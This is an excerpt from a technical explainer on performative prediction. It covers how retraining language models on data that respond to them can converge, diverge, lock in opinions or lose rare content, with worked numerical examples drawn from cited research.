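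Delay has the opposite effect when people react strongly against the model. With b = −2, the resting point is 0.13, or 53 percent "yes", and the factor per retraining is 3q − 2. Monthly retraining gives a factor of 0.7, and the stance approaches the resting point without alternating around it. At an interval of four months the factor is −0.03, so one retraining removes almost all of the distance to the resting point. At ten months the factor is −0.95 and the loop still converges, but at eleven months the factor is −1.06 and the swings grow. With yearly retraining, the share of "yes" would swing from 78 percent to 24 percent between the tenth and eleventh retrainings.

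In general, retraining converges when b lies between −(1 + q)/(1 − q) and 1. The upper limit does not depend on how often the developer retrains. The lower limit is −19 with monthly retraining and −1.8 with yearly retraining, and it approaches −1 as the interval grows. Frequent retraining allows a more negative b because it interrupts an overreaction before it has fully developed.

Slow responses also give a developer time to correct a bad release. In the lock-in example, where people produce 0.4 + 2·tanh(m), a single model at 30 percent "yes" moved the loop from 91 percent to 21 because people responded immediately. If people instead move a tenth of the remaining way to their full response each month, replacing that model after 17 months leaves them just above the tipping point, and further retraining brings them back to 91 percent, but replacing it after 18 months is too late.

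### Estimating the eventual response

A developer who measures people's reaction a month after a release sees only a small part of it. With r = 0.1 and b = 1.2, a model that is one unit higher raises people's stance by only 0.12 in the first month, although the eventual response is strong enough to cause a runaway.

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) presents a method for estimating the eventual response without waiting for it. The developer uses recent deployments to estimate how much the next data change with the model (the first slope) and with the previous data (the second slope). In one dimension, the eventual response is the first slope divided by one minus the second. With b = 0.5, the slopes are 0.05 and 0.9, and the formula recovers b, since 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

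The method uses this estimate to search for the model with the lowest loss once people have stopped changing in response to it, which is the long-run equivalent of a performatively optimal model. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare the problem to reinforcement learning, with the current data distribution as the state and each deployment as an action. Specialised methods can be more efficient than general reinforcement learning because the developer sees samples of the data, not just a reward.

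Estimating the two slopes separately requires models whose stance differs from people's current stance. If the developer retrains every month and each model copies people's latest stance, the developer can estimate only the combined factor of 0.95. People with r = 0.1, s = 0.4 and b = 0.5 would produce this factor, but so would people with r = 0.05, s = 0.8 and b = 0, who ignore the model and are drifting toward 0.8 for other reasons. Both populations would follow the same path from 0.4 to 0.8. Izzo and colleagues add small random changes to each deployed model partly to avoid this problem.

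As with performative gradient descent, the developer must know the general form of the data, and she now needs at least twice as many past deployments as there are parameters. One suggestion for a neural network is to estimate only the response to a simple summary of the model, such as a credit score, if the developer knows which summary people react to.

### Collecting data while people adapt

A developer may also wait between releases to collect more data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this "lazy" deployment and compare it with "greedy" deployment, in which the developer releases an update after every data point. Their analysis assumes that people respond to each release immediately, so a longer interval reduces sampling error but does not give people more time to change their minds.

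Greedy deployment needs about 10,000 data points and as many releases, ignoring constants, to come within a typical distance of 0.01 of the stable model. Under lazy deployment, the developer collects more data before each successive release. She needs about 100 releases and a million data points if the amount grows with the square of the release number, or about ten releases and 100,000 data points if it grows with the fourth power. The number of releases cannot fall much below what full retraining needs, which was 56 in the running example with b = 0.9.

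In their experiments, schedules that grew slowly made faster progress at first, while schedules that grew quickly did better in the long run and used far fewer releases. Fewer releases can also benefit users, who have to adapt to each new model.

When people respond slowly, a long collection period mixes data from different stages of their response. Using only the latest data reflects current opinion most accurately but discards most of the sample. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise for systems that learn policies from rewards. The developer keeps each policy deployed for several rounds and trains the next one on data from all of them, using more from recent rounds, for example 1.1 times as much from each round as from the one before.

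Their theory covers environments that respond gradually to a policy, such as the users of a chatbot. Unlike Brown and colleagues, they use separate parameters for the environment's dependence on the policy and on its own past. These parameters affect how large a penalty is needed to supply the necessary curvature, and a larger penalty moves the policy further from the one with the highest reward. In the finite-sample bounds, the penalty needed for immediate retraining grows with dependence on the past, while the penalty needed for delayed retraining grows with dependence on the policy. Delay therefore permits a much smaller penalty when users change slowly and a single policy affects them only a little each round.

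As before, delaying retraining reduces the number of retrainings needed but may increase the number of rounds. Mixing data from several rounds keeps this advantage and reduces the data needed per round. With a growth rate of 1.1, each round needs about 37 percent as much data as it would without mixing if there are three rounds between retrainings, and about 9 percent if there are very many. The theory allows a growth rate this low only if the environment depends strongly on its past, which is also when older data are most informative.

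Rank and colleagues tested the three methods in a simulated grid world, where one agent proposed moves and a second, slowly adapting agent sometimes overrode them. The mixed method settled fastest, although it retrained only a third as often as immediate retraining. The researchers measured each run's distance from its own final behaviour, so the test shows how quickly the methods settled but not whether they reached the theoretically stable policy. Like Chen and Huang's algorithm, the theory is impractical for open-ended conversation, which has too many possible situations.

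In the running example, older data also have an effect unrelated to sample size. Suppose the developer retrains once a year, either on the last month's text or on equal amounts from all twelve months. The table gives the factor by which each retraining changes the distance from the resting point in the long run.

| Feedback strength b | Last month only | All twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
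| 1.2 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| −2 | 1.15, alternating | 0.72, with swings |

Including the whole year's text slightly slows convergence when b = 0.5 and divergence when b = 1.2. When b = −2, it makes an otherwise diverging loop converge, because the early months contain text from people who have not yet reacted strongly against the model. A developer who trains on only the newest text to keep her model current could therefore cause swings that the older text would have damped.

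### When people try to influence the next model

In all of these examples, people respond to the model without considering how the developer will respond to them. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study people who do, and find that how quickly each side adapts relative to the other can change the outcome they reach.

Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the developer retrains it every few hours and the spammers change their emails only once a week, the spammers do better by choosing emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted. The slower side effectively moves first, as the leader, and the faster side follows.

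Zrnic and colleagues describe a real ride-hailing case from earlier research. Drivers sometimes coordinated to log out of an app in large numbers. The pricing algorithm raised fares in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers then logged back in.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that a developer who retrains slowly enough can reach her best outcome as leader, while one who retrains fast enough lets the other side reach its own best outcome as leader. Both sides can prefer the second case. In one example, a firm uses linear regression to predict an outcome from people's features, and people want high predictions. Suppose there is one feature with a true weight of 1, and people can raise it by up to 2 without changing the outcome.

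If the firm is slow, people raise the feature by the full 2. The firm's best weight is then 0.2, which raises people's predictions by 0.4 and adds 0.4 to the firm's loss. If the firm is fast, people know that the weight will fall to 1/(1 + u²) after they raise the feature by u. Their gain is u/(1 + u²), which is highest at u = 1, so they raise the feature by only 1. The firm then uses a weight of 0.5, people gain 0.5, and the firm's added loss falls to 0.25. Both sides do better because the smaller change keeps the feature more informative. The regression has no constant term; if it had one, that term could cancel a change that everyone makes. For logistic regression, where only people with the unfavourable label alter their features, Zrnic and colleagues again find that neither side is worse off when people lead, and that both are sometimes better off.

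Gradual changes of opinion probably don't fit this theory well. It assumes that people learn to choose actions that serve a goal, and that in the long run they do about as well as if they had always taken the best single action. Someone who slowly adopts a chatbot's view of car-free centres isn't choosing her opinion to influence the next model. The theory also treats the whole population as one player. A single writer has almost no effect on the next model, so she has no reason to hold back to influence it unless she coordinates with others, as the drivers did.

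An organised campaign would fit the theory better, because the campaigners would be acting strategically. For example, a company might publish thousands of favourable articles about its products so that the next chatbot would recommend them, and its best plan would depend on how soon the developer retrained. The theory's predictions would still hold only if one side revised its choices much faster than the other. If both did so every few months, neither would clearly be the leader.

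The speed at which preferences change also matters when a developer trains on users' choices between outputs, as a later section explains.

### Influence from a model that never changes

Opinion can keep changing even if the developer never retrains the model, because people influence one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that edits the posts people write for each other on a social network.

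They first measured whether such editing changes the opinions in the posts. Nine language models edited human-written texts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on many topics. When Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, improved posts from one dataset, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism.

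Tsirtsis and colleagues then added this editing to a standard model of opinion change. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of her original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions she reads, with weight 1 − λ. In the simplest version, the language model moves every post a fraction a of the way toward a fixed point ν. These opinions always converge, because everyone gives some weight to her original opinion and the editing shrinks the differences between posts.

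The eventual shift can be much larger than the effect of a single edit. If everyone has the same λ and the network is balanced, so that everyone exerts as much influence in total as she receives, the average opinion shifts by

(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ) × a) × the average one-off bias

where the one-off bias is the change from editing everyone's original opinion once. Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, and the language model moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.80. The one-off bias is 0.04. If λ is 0.3, the average eventually rises by 0.076 to 0.476. If λ is 0.1, it rises by 0.189 to 0.589, and a population that leaned against the proposal now leans in favour. The amplification occurs because people read opinions that earlier edits have already shifted, and the language model edits their replies in turn.

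In simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60 percent of whom let Gemma edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The network and the editing bias came from real data, but the users' opinions and their responses to one another were simulated. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that confirming the effect would require a large study of real users. If the effect is real, a test of how one edited post affects one reader would greatly underestimate the model's eventual influence on the population, and so the feedback strength b that matters for retraining.

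Keeping a model fixed can also have a different final effect on people than retraining it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) compares the two cases for writers whose word choices gradually approach a mixture of the words they prefer and the words the model uses. When the model is retrained, its word choices also move gradually toward the writers' average.

Suppose one writer prefers never to use a certain phrase and another prefers to use it 40 percent of the time when it would fit. Each gives equal weight to their own preference and the model's habits. If a fixed model uses the phrase 60 percent of the time, the writers end up at 30 and 50 percent. If the developer keeps retraining the model on their writing, the model ends up at 20 percent and the writers at 10 and 30 percent. How quickly the writers and the model adapt does not affect these figures.

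In this example, retraining brings the writers' average back to what they originally preferred, because each writer moves only partway toward the model and none exaggerates its habits. It does not restore the difference between them, which shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20 whether the model is fixed or retrained.

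## Data that the model has not influenced

The two writers in the previous example kept their own preferences, and retraining on their text brought the average back to what they originally preferred. Hardt proves a much broader result of this kind. If even a small part of what people produce doesn't depend on the deployed model, and the developer limits how extreme the model can become, retraining converges to the direction of that part, even when people's response to the model is many times stronger. Hardt calls this part a "stable signal", and in the running example it is the independent signal s.

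### Retraining with a penalty

Suppose the developer again records each writer's stance y in log-odds and uses squared loss, but adds a penalty for extreme stances. She chooses the stance m that minimizes the average of

(m − y)² + δ × m²

where δ sets the size of the penalty. People's average stance is s + b × mₜ, so the slope of this loss is 2 × (m − s − b × mₜ) + 2δ × m. Setting the slope to zero gives the next model:

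mₜ₊₁ = (s + b × mₜ)/(1 + δ)

Each retraining now multiplies the distance from the resting point by b/(1 + δ) instead of b. Retraining therefore converges from every starting point exactly when the absolute value of b is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any b. Developers normally use such penalties, called regularization, to help a model generalize from limited data. Here the penalty weakens the feedback, so it would be needed even with unlimited data.

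The resting point moves to s/(1 + δ − b). The table shows the effect on the loop with s = 0.4 and b = 1.2, which diverges without a penalty.

| Penalty δ | Factor per retraining | Model's resting stance | Model's share of "yes" | People's share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 4.00 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 79% | 88% |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 60% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 52% | 62% |

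With one question, "direction" only means which side of an even split the model ends up on. In every row, the model ends up on the "yes" side, which is where people would lean without a model, but with a penalty of 0.3 almost nobody writes "no". When δ equals b, the model settles at exactly 60 percent "yes", the rate at which people would write "yes" independently, but people still respond to the model and write "yes" 71 percent of the time.

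A developer who knows b can recover the size of the signal by multiplying the resting stance by 1 + δ − b. With δ = 0.5, this gives 1.33 × 0.3 = 0.4. The result is very sensitive to errors in b when the penalty is barely large enough. With δ = 0.3, a developer who thought b was 1.1 instead of 1.2 would estimate s as 0.8, twice its true value. A later section explains how to estimate b from successive models.

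The penalty does not lead retraining to the original loop's stable model. That model has a stance of −2, on the opposite side of an even split from s. This reversal happens whenever b is above one. Hardt's result is about recovering the independent signal, which is a different goal from performative stability when positive feedback is strong.

Perdomo and colleagues had already used a penalty to stabilize retraining when the loss is convex but not strongly convex. In their counterexample with a linear loss, if a penalty of 0.05 × θ² is added, each retraining multiplies θ by −0.1, so θ quickly approaches 0 instead of alternating between 1 and −1. They prove that for smooth convex losses on a bounded region, a small quadratic penalty leads to a model with nearly the lowest performative risk. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) examines how large such a penalty should be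 in linear regression, including when some features are only spuriously related to the outcome.

### Direction across several topics

With several topics, s is a list of stances, and its direction consists of their signs and relative sizes. If the feedback strength is the same for every topic, the penalty and the feedback rescale all the stances equally, so their ranking doesn't change. Hardt's main example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. People watch partly because a video is good and partly because the platform displays it prominently. The model may also change which videos people see most often. This doesn't affect the result as long as no video disappears completely, because the best prediction for one video depends only on how people respond to that video.

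Hardt illustrates the principle with clicks that depend 90 percent on display ranking and 10 percent on quality. This loop converges even without a penalty, and its limit is exactly the quality, since 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. But it takes 22 rounds to remove 90 percent of an initial error.

The ranking may change if people respond more strongly to the model on some topics than on others. Suppose the independent signal is 0.4 on car-free centres and 0.2 on fuel taxes, which correspond to 60 and 55 percent "yes". If b is 0.5 for car-free centres and 1.2 for fuel taxes, a penalty of 0.5 produces resting stances of 0.4 and 0.67. The model's "yes" rate is then 60 percent on car-free centres and 66 percent on fuel taxes, which reverses people's own ranking. Opinions on different subjects probably differ in how easily a chatbot can change them, so this limitation matters more for a chatbot than for a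 ranking of similar videos.

As an alternative to the penalty, the developer can normalize the model's stances by rescaling the whole list to a fixed length after each retraining, before deployment. Suppose the independent signal has length a, the deployed list has length 1, and the feedback has strength b. If φ is the angle between the deployed list and the signal, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(a + b), which is below one for any positive b. With feedback nine times as strong as the signal, a model that starts at right angles to the signal is within 10 degrees of it after 24 rounds.

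The theorem excludes a first model that points in exactly the opposite direction from the signal. A random starting point would almost never do this when there are many topics, but with only one question, any model that leans the wrong way does. In the running example with b = 1.2, a normalized model at −1 leads people to produce 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, which the developer rescales to −1. The model therefore stays at −1, even though most people would write "yes" without it.

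Neither method is a standard part of language model training. Developers do use weight decay, but it penalizes large weights, whereas Hardt's penalty applies to the predictions. A closer equivalent would be to train a chatbot to express weaker stances on contested questions than its training text does. The developer would have to decide which questions are contested, and accept that the model would predict what people write less accurately than it could.

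### Mixing human and model-written text

Hardt's results for language models don't need a penalty, because they concern a loop in which the feedback can't exceed the model's own stance. The developer trains on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the latest model. Mixing two bodies of text averages their percentages, not their log-odds, so the rest of this section uses percentages. If λ is the share of model-written text, h is the share of "yes" in human text, and pₜ is the model's share, then

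pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ) × h + λ × pₜ

Each round multiplies the difference between the model and human text by λ, the share of the training text that comes from the model. Even when that share is 90 percent, only 35 percent of the difference remains after ten rounds. If people are at 60 percent and the first model is at 80 percent, the model is at 67 percent after those ten rounds. The same equation applies to the probability of every next word in every context.

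The share of fresh text can also decline over time without preventing convergence, provided that the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial size. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and half of the initial error never disappears.

Developers also keep old data. Suppose each round adds fixed amounts of fresh human text and model-written text to a pool that retains everything. The model already matches the pool, so adding its own text leaves the pool's percentages unchanged, and only the fresh text corrects them. But as the pool grows, each round's fresh text makes up a smaller fraction of it. Hardt shows that the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t to the power −f, where f is the fresh share of each round's additions.

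Error shrinks much more slowly when the developer keeps old data than when it trains only on the latest mixture. If a tenth of each round's additions are fresh and the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, 81 percent of the initial error remains after ten rounds. Halving the initial error takes about 1,500 rounds, compared with seven when the developer discards old data. The slow rate does no harm if the initial pool already represents people accurately, since there is no error to correct.

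The share of model-written text on the web is substantial but still well below these examples. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The figure was 27.5 percent for pages on the least connected sites and 11.6 percent for pages on the most connected. The overall share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, and at that rate it would reach half by late 2029. These figures are only a rough guide to λ because they count pages instead of words, include human text that a model edited, and leave out the synthetic data that developers generate themselves.

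### Finite samples and model collapse

In Hardt's equations, a model trained entirely on its own output does not change. Model collapse, in which such models lose rare content, requires training on a finite sample, which the equations leave out. If a phrase occurs once in 10,000 answers on average, a sample of 10,000 answers misses it 37 percent of the time. A model that copies such a sample exactly will never produce the phrase, and no later model can recover it without outside data.

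*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tests how well sampling alone explains the loss. Le trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous two, on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He trained each later model on the same amount of text, combining the previous model's output with fresh sentences from the book. The table shows the number of rare words in the training text after 12 generations as a share of the initial number.

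| Training text for each new model | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% |
| 10% fresh | 49% |
| 30% fresh | 75% |
| 50% fresh | 86% |
| All text from past rounds | 100% |

A calculation that drew words at random from the previous text predicted the results to within three percentage points at every share of fresh data. It was less accurate for OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, when each generation started from the pretrained weights. When this model was trained only on model output, it kept 59 percent of rare words after ten generations, whereas the calculation had predicted 33 percent. Le suggests that the pretrained weights supplied words that the training text had lost.

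Filtering can make the loss of rare words much worse. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* separates the random losses caused by sampling from the effect of choosing which text to publish. In Le's experiments with OPT-125m, keeping the half of the samples to which the model assigned the highest probability left 5 percent of rare words, compared with 57 percent for a random half. Removing unusual text to improve quality may therefore speed up collapse.

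Researchers still disagree about how serious a threat model collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives a pessimistic reading of the literature, describing collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, possible even when the synthetic share is small, and generally irreversible.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) argues that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete all their old data after each round. Schaeffer and colleagues find eight definitions of collapse in the literature, ranging from any increase in loss to an increase without limit. In one dispute, image quality became twice as bad by the fifth round and then stopped getting worse. One group of researchers called this collapse, while another cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.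 Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare content a real danger, especially for groups poorly represented in the data.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, show that whether keeping the original data prevents collapse depends on the assumptions. In their setting, the developer starts with real data, then adds only model-written data and keeps everything. If the model's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters and the data identify those parameters well enough, the error stays small even as the real share approaches zero. The sample in each round has to grow only slightly with the number of rounds. They also construct cases without these assumptions in which the first model is excellent but the second can already be very poor, even though all the original data are still in the pool.

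One theoretical result, often cited as showing that a little synthetic data is harmful, concerns a single round of training in which some labels come from a fixed, faulty source. It therefore doesn't describe a loop in which each model learns from its predecessors.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) covers retraining with finite samples, fresh data and a growing pool. If a learning method's error on n real samples falls as n^(−p), its error after t rounds of retraining falls as t^(−p) or t^(−f), whichever is slower, where f is the fresh share of the data. For a simple average, p is 1/2, so raising the fresh share above 1/2 does not improve the rate. Below 1/2, the rate matches Hardt's.

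Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model for 50 rounds. With no real data, the model's output lost almost all its diversity, but with 10 percent real data, the output stayed diverse and the model kept improving on unseen text. Their theory doesn't yet cover the cross-entropy loss used to train such models. On current evidence, a steady supply of human text prevents the catastrophic form of collapse, but some rare content is likely to be lost whenever model-written text replaces human text.

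### Outside data that change

A developer can also weaken feedback by adding reference data, which come from a source that the deployed model doesn't influence. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, a share α of the data comes from an outside distribution, Pₜ, that may change over time. This reduces the contraction factor to (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the running example with squared loss and b = 1.2, retraining converges if more than a sixth of the data comes from outside.

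When the outside data change, however, so does the stable model. If α is constant, it moves between rounds by at most

αβ/(γ − (1 − α)εβ) × W₁(Pₜ, Pₜ₊₁)

Suppose half of the data come from outside and the average outside stance rises by 0.1. The formula gives a movement of 0.125 for the stable model, which is exact in this example. The stable model moves further than the outside data because people respond to the change in the model. If the outside stance kept rising by 0.1 every round, the deployed model would eventually trail the current stable model by about 0.31.

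The researchers tested this trade-off with a simulated response to a credit-scoring model, based on records of 30,000 people. They added up how much worse each deployed model performed than that round's stable model. Keeping the outside distribution's share high for longer reduced this total when that distribution was fixed, but keeping the share high increased the total when the distribution jumped at random.

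Facts can change between one generation of a language model and the next. Le simulated this with 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities, who could move between generations. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights retained facts that had become false. When 30 percent of the text was fresh and each person had a 40 percent chance of moving per generation, these models named an outdated city for 21 percent of people, compared with at most 3 percent for models trained entirely on fresh text. But inheriting weights also helped models retain rare facts. When nobody moved, models that inherited weights and trained on 30 percent fresh text were right about 65 percent of people, compared with 55 percent for those trained entirely on fresh text.

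### When human text echoes the model

The language model results are based on the assumption that fresh human text is independent of the model, which is doubtful for text written since chatbots became common. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave a random 55 of them access to a chatbot. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took a neutral position. The participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may already have differed from the others.

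A second test avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 student essays from 2021 and had three language models revise them using feedback from human experts. The models' revisions changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions did, and in a consistent direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

The effect also seems to reach published text in many languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words a language model overuses have become more common in news writing, while comparable words have not. Journalists may be publishing model-written sentences or picking up the vocabulary themselves. Either way, a developer who labels such articles as fresh human data overstates how independent they are of language models.

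To see what this does to retraining, suppose that human text gives a weight of 0.6 to people's own view, h, and 0.4 to the model's. Suppose also that half of the training text is model-written. The next model's share of "yes" is then

0.5 × p + 0.5 × (0.6 × h + 0.4 × p) = 0.7 × p + 0.3 × h

The model keeps a weight of c = 0.7 on itself, although half of its training text is nominally fresh. If people's own view doesn't change, the model still converges to it, but more slowly. After ten rounds, 2.8 percent of the initial error remains, compared with 0.1 percent if the human text were fully independent.

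The outcome is different if the model also changes what people think. In the table, people start at 60 percent "yes" and the model at 80 percent, and people's own views move 10 percent of the way toward the model each round.

| Retrainings | Model | People's own view | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 74.0% | 62.0% | 12.0 |
| 2 | 70.4% | 63.2% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 68.2% | 63.9% | 4.3 |
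| 5 | 66.2% | 64.6% | 1.6 |
| Limit | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0 |

In each round, the model closes 0.3 of the gap between its view and people's, and people close 0.1 of it. Retraining converges, but people's views shift permanently by a quarter of the initial gap, to 0.75 times their first view plus 0.25 times the model's. The final model matches people perfectly, so comparing it with current human text would reveal no error.

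If people move a fraction k of the way toward the model each round, the permanent share is k/(k + 1 − c). More model-written text increases this share, because the model stays wrong for longer while people adapt. The share is 14 percent with no model-written text (c = 0.4) and 45 percent when 80 percent of the text is model-written (c = 0.88). If people moved 1 percent of the way each round, the share in the original example would be 3 percent. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured k or c for a real question.

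Hardt's earlier result, that retraining eventually removes the first model's influence even when the independent signal varies, doesn't apply here. It compares two starting models retrained with the same sequence of signals, but in this example a different first model would have changed people's views and therefore the signals. Once people's percentage and the model's are equal, neither changes, whatever that percentage is. The first model helps determine which percentage they reach.

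For the same reason, small biases can accumulate. Suppose that another stage of training raises every new model's share of "yes" by two points. The gap between the model's share and people's settles at five points, and people's share rises by half a point per round for as long as retraining continues. A test of any single model would show only a modest, constant bias.

The permanent change depends on people having no lasting attachment to their original view. If they kept giving that view even a little weight, both they and the model would eventually return to 60 percent. People may keep giving weight to opinions they formed through personal experience, whereas their views on an unfamiliar subject may come largely from the chatbot.

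Le points out that people may also stop producing independent information because the model is useful. In his theoretical model, people can find out a fact themselves, at a cost of 0.3 times the value of a correct answer, or ask the model for free and write down its answer. While the model is more than 70 percent accurate, people do better by asking, so fewer find out facts themselves and the next model learns from more copies of the previous model's answers. Accuracy falls until it reaches 70 percent, where people are on average no better off than without the model.

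This result assumes that finding out takes everyone the same effort. When the effort varies between people, those who need the most still benefit. Easy verification also helps. If checking an answer takes an effort of 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93, and what the checkers write is correct. Le derived and simulated these results but did not test them on real users. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) also finds, in a simple simulation, that growing reliance on AI can push people and models into a state with little diversity.

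Text from before chatbots existed is the most obvious source of reference data for a developer who wants to undo such a shift. Suppose that people and the model have settled at 65 percent, and that a tenth of the training text in each round now comes from an archive at 60 percent. Both will eventually return to 60 percent, but people's view will take about 33 rounds to get halfway. The archive would also pull the model toward 60 percent if people had changed their minds for good reasons of their own, such as living in a city that had closed its centre to cars.

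## Fine-tuning on human preferences that the model has shaped

A developer can also show people several of the model's answers and train the next model on the ones they choose. Unlike training on text, which copies people's views, this compounds their preferences with each new model, so even a slight preference can eventually dominate the model's answers. If people also come to prefer whatever the model produces, the first model can determine which answer dominates.

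### Selection by users with fixed preferences

Suppose users see K answers and choose one, with each answer's probability proportional to e^(τ × reward). The reward measures how well an answer fits their preferences, and τ sets how sharply they distinguish between rewards. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to learn from human comparisons. In 2024, Damien Ferbach and co-authors proved that repeated retraining on such choices implicitly optimizes the users' preferences, provided those preferences stay fixed.

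In the running example, suppose users shown one "yes" and one "no" choose the "yes" 52 percent of the time. If they choose from a very large set of answers, each round multiplies the model's odds of "yes" by 52/48, which adds 0.08 to its stance. This is a loop with b = 1, so the stance drifts steadily and never settles. A model that starts at an even split passes 99 percent "yes" after 58 rounds, or after 114 if users see only two answers at a time.

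This calculation assumes that all users share a slight preference and choose with some randomness. If instead 52 percent of users always wanted "yes", 48 percent always wanted "no", and everyone saw many answers, then 52 percent of the chosen answers and of the model's answers would be "yes" in every round. If users saw only two answers at a time, the model would still drift to "yes", because users who see two "yes" answers can't choose a "no".

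*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which the company that owns the model selects outputs for training, and the public then adds to later data by choosing which of the new model's outputs to share. Both have fixed preferences, and model-written data eventually far outweigh the original human data. If the owner and the public have the same favourite outputs, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared favourites survive. If there is no overlap, only outputs among the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences determine which ones.

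The owner's dominance in the last case depends on the assumption that each new model exactly matches the owner's selection. Suppose the owner rates three answers at 1, 0.8 and 0, while the public rates them at 0, 0.8 and 1. If each new model learned only from answers that had passed both selections, and both sides saw many candidates, an answer's odds would grow with the sum of its two ratings. The second answer would win with a total of 1.6, against 1 for each of the others, although neither side rates it highest.

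Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can at once keep outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the first model.

### Preferences that follow the model

Wei and colleagues let users' preferences change as well. They describe each output by a list of features, such as its topic or style, and users' preferences by a list of weights on those features. The reward is the match between the two lists, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each round has four steps:

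1. The model generates K candidates.
2. Users choose one, following the rule above.
3. The developer trains the next model on a mixture of chosen outputs, with a share of η, and reference data, with a share of 1 − η. (In earlier sections, η was a step size.)
4. Users' preferences move a fraction r of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs.

If p_ref is the distribution of the reference data, the probability of an output x in the next model is

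pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × pₜ(x) × H(x)

where H(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the share of x.

Without reference data (η = 1), the loop can settle on any single output. Once the model produces only that output, users have no alternative to choose, and their preferences drift toward it. A mixture of outputs can persist only if users rate them all equally. For example, if users don't care how the model phrases a "yes", several phrasings can persist.

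In the two-answer case, the first model can create a preference in users that retraining then reinforces. Suppose users start out indifferent between "yes" and "no", but the first model outputs "yes" 60 percent of the time. Let τ be 1 and r be 0.1, let users choose from many candidates, and let the two answers have no features in common. The model's share of "yes" rises slowly at first, to 64 percent after five rounds, then reaches 79 percent after ten, 95 percent after 15 and 99 percent after 18. If the first model had output "yes" 40 percent of the time, retraining with the same users would have led to a model that almost always output "no".

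Wei and colleagues' lock-in theorem covers only loops that start close to a single output. With τ = 5, many candidates, and outputs that share no features, the favoured output must already make up at least 87.5 percent of what the model produces, and users' preferences must already lean strongly toward it. With two candidates at a time, the required share rises to 99.996 percent. Calculations and simulations support lock-in from a more even start, as in the example, but the theorem does not cover that case.

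### How much reference data the theory requires

To see why reference data can prevent lock-in, compare two loops that use the same reference data but start with different models and preferences. The reference data are identical, so only the chosen outputs can keep the two models apart. Let Δp be the distance between the models, measured as the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs, and let Δw be the distance between the users' preferences. After one round, the distance between the models is at most

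η × (L_p × Δp + L_w × Δw)

where L_p and L_w limit how much the chosen outputs can change with the model and with users' preferences. Preferences follow the models, and the average features of two models differ by at most 2 × Δp. In the long run, Δw therefore contributes at most twice as much as Δp, and both distances shrink to zero if

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

The loop then has exactly one resting point and reaches it from any start. The adjustment rate r affects only how quickly this happens.

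The constants are L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ × e^(4τ), which grow very quickly with τ. For comparison, the exact limit on η has a simple form for two answers with no features in common, if the reference data are evenly split and users see many candidates. If the model's share of "yes" is 1/2 + x, with x small, users whose preferences have caught up rate "yes" higher than "no" by 2x. This raises the chosen share of "yes" by a further τx/2. The next model's share is 1/2 + η × (1 + τ/2) × x, so the lead of "yes" shrinks only if η is below 1/(1 + τ/2).

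| Choice sharpness τ | Largest η under the theorem | Exact limit with two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.28% | 67% |
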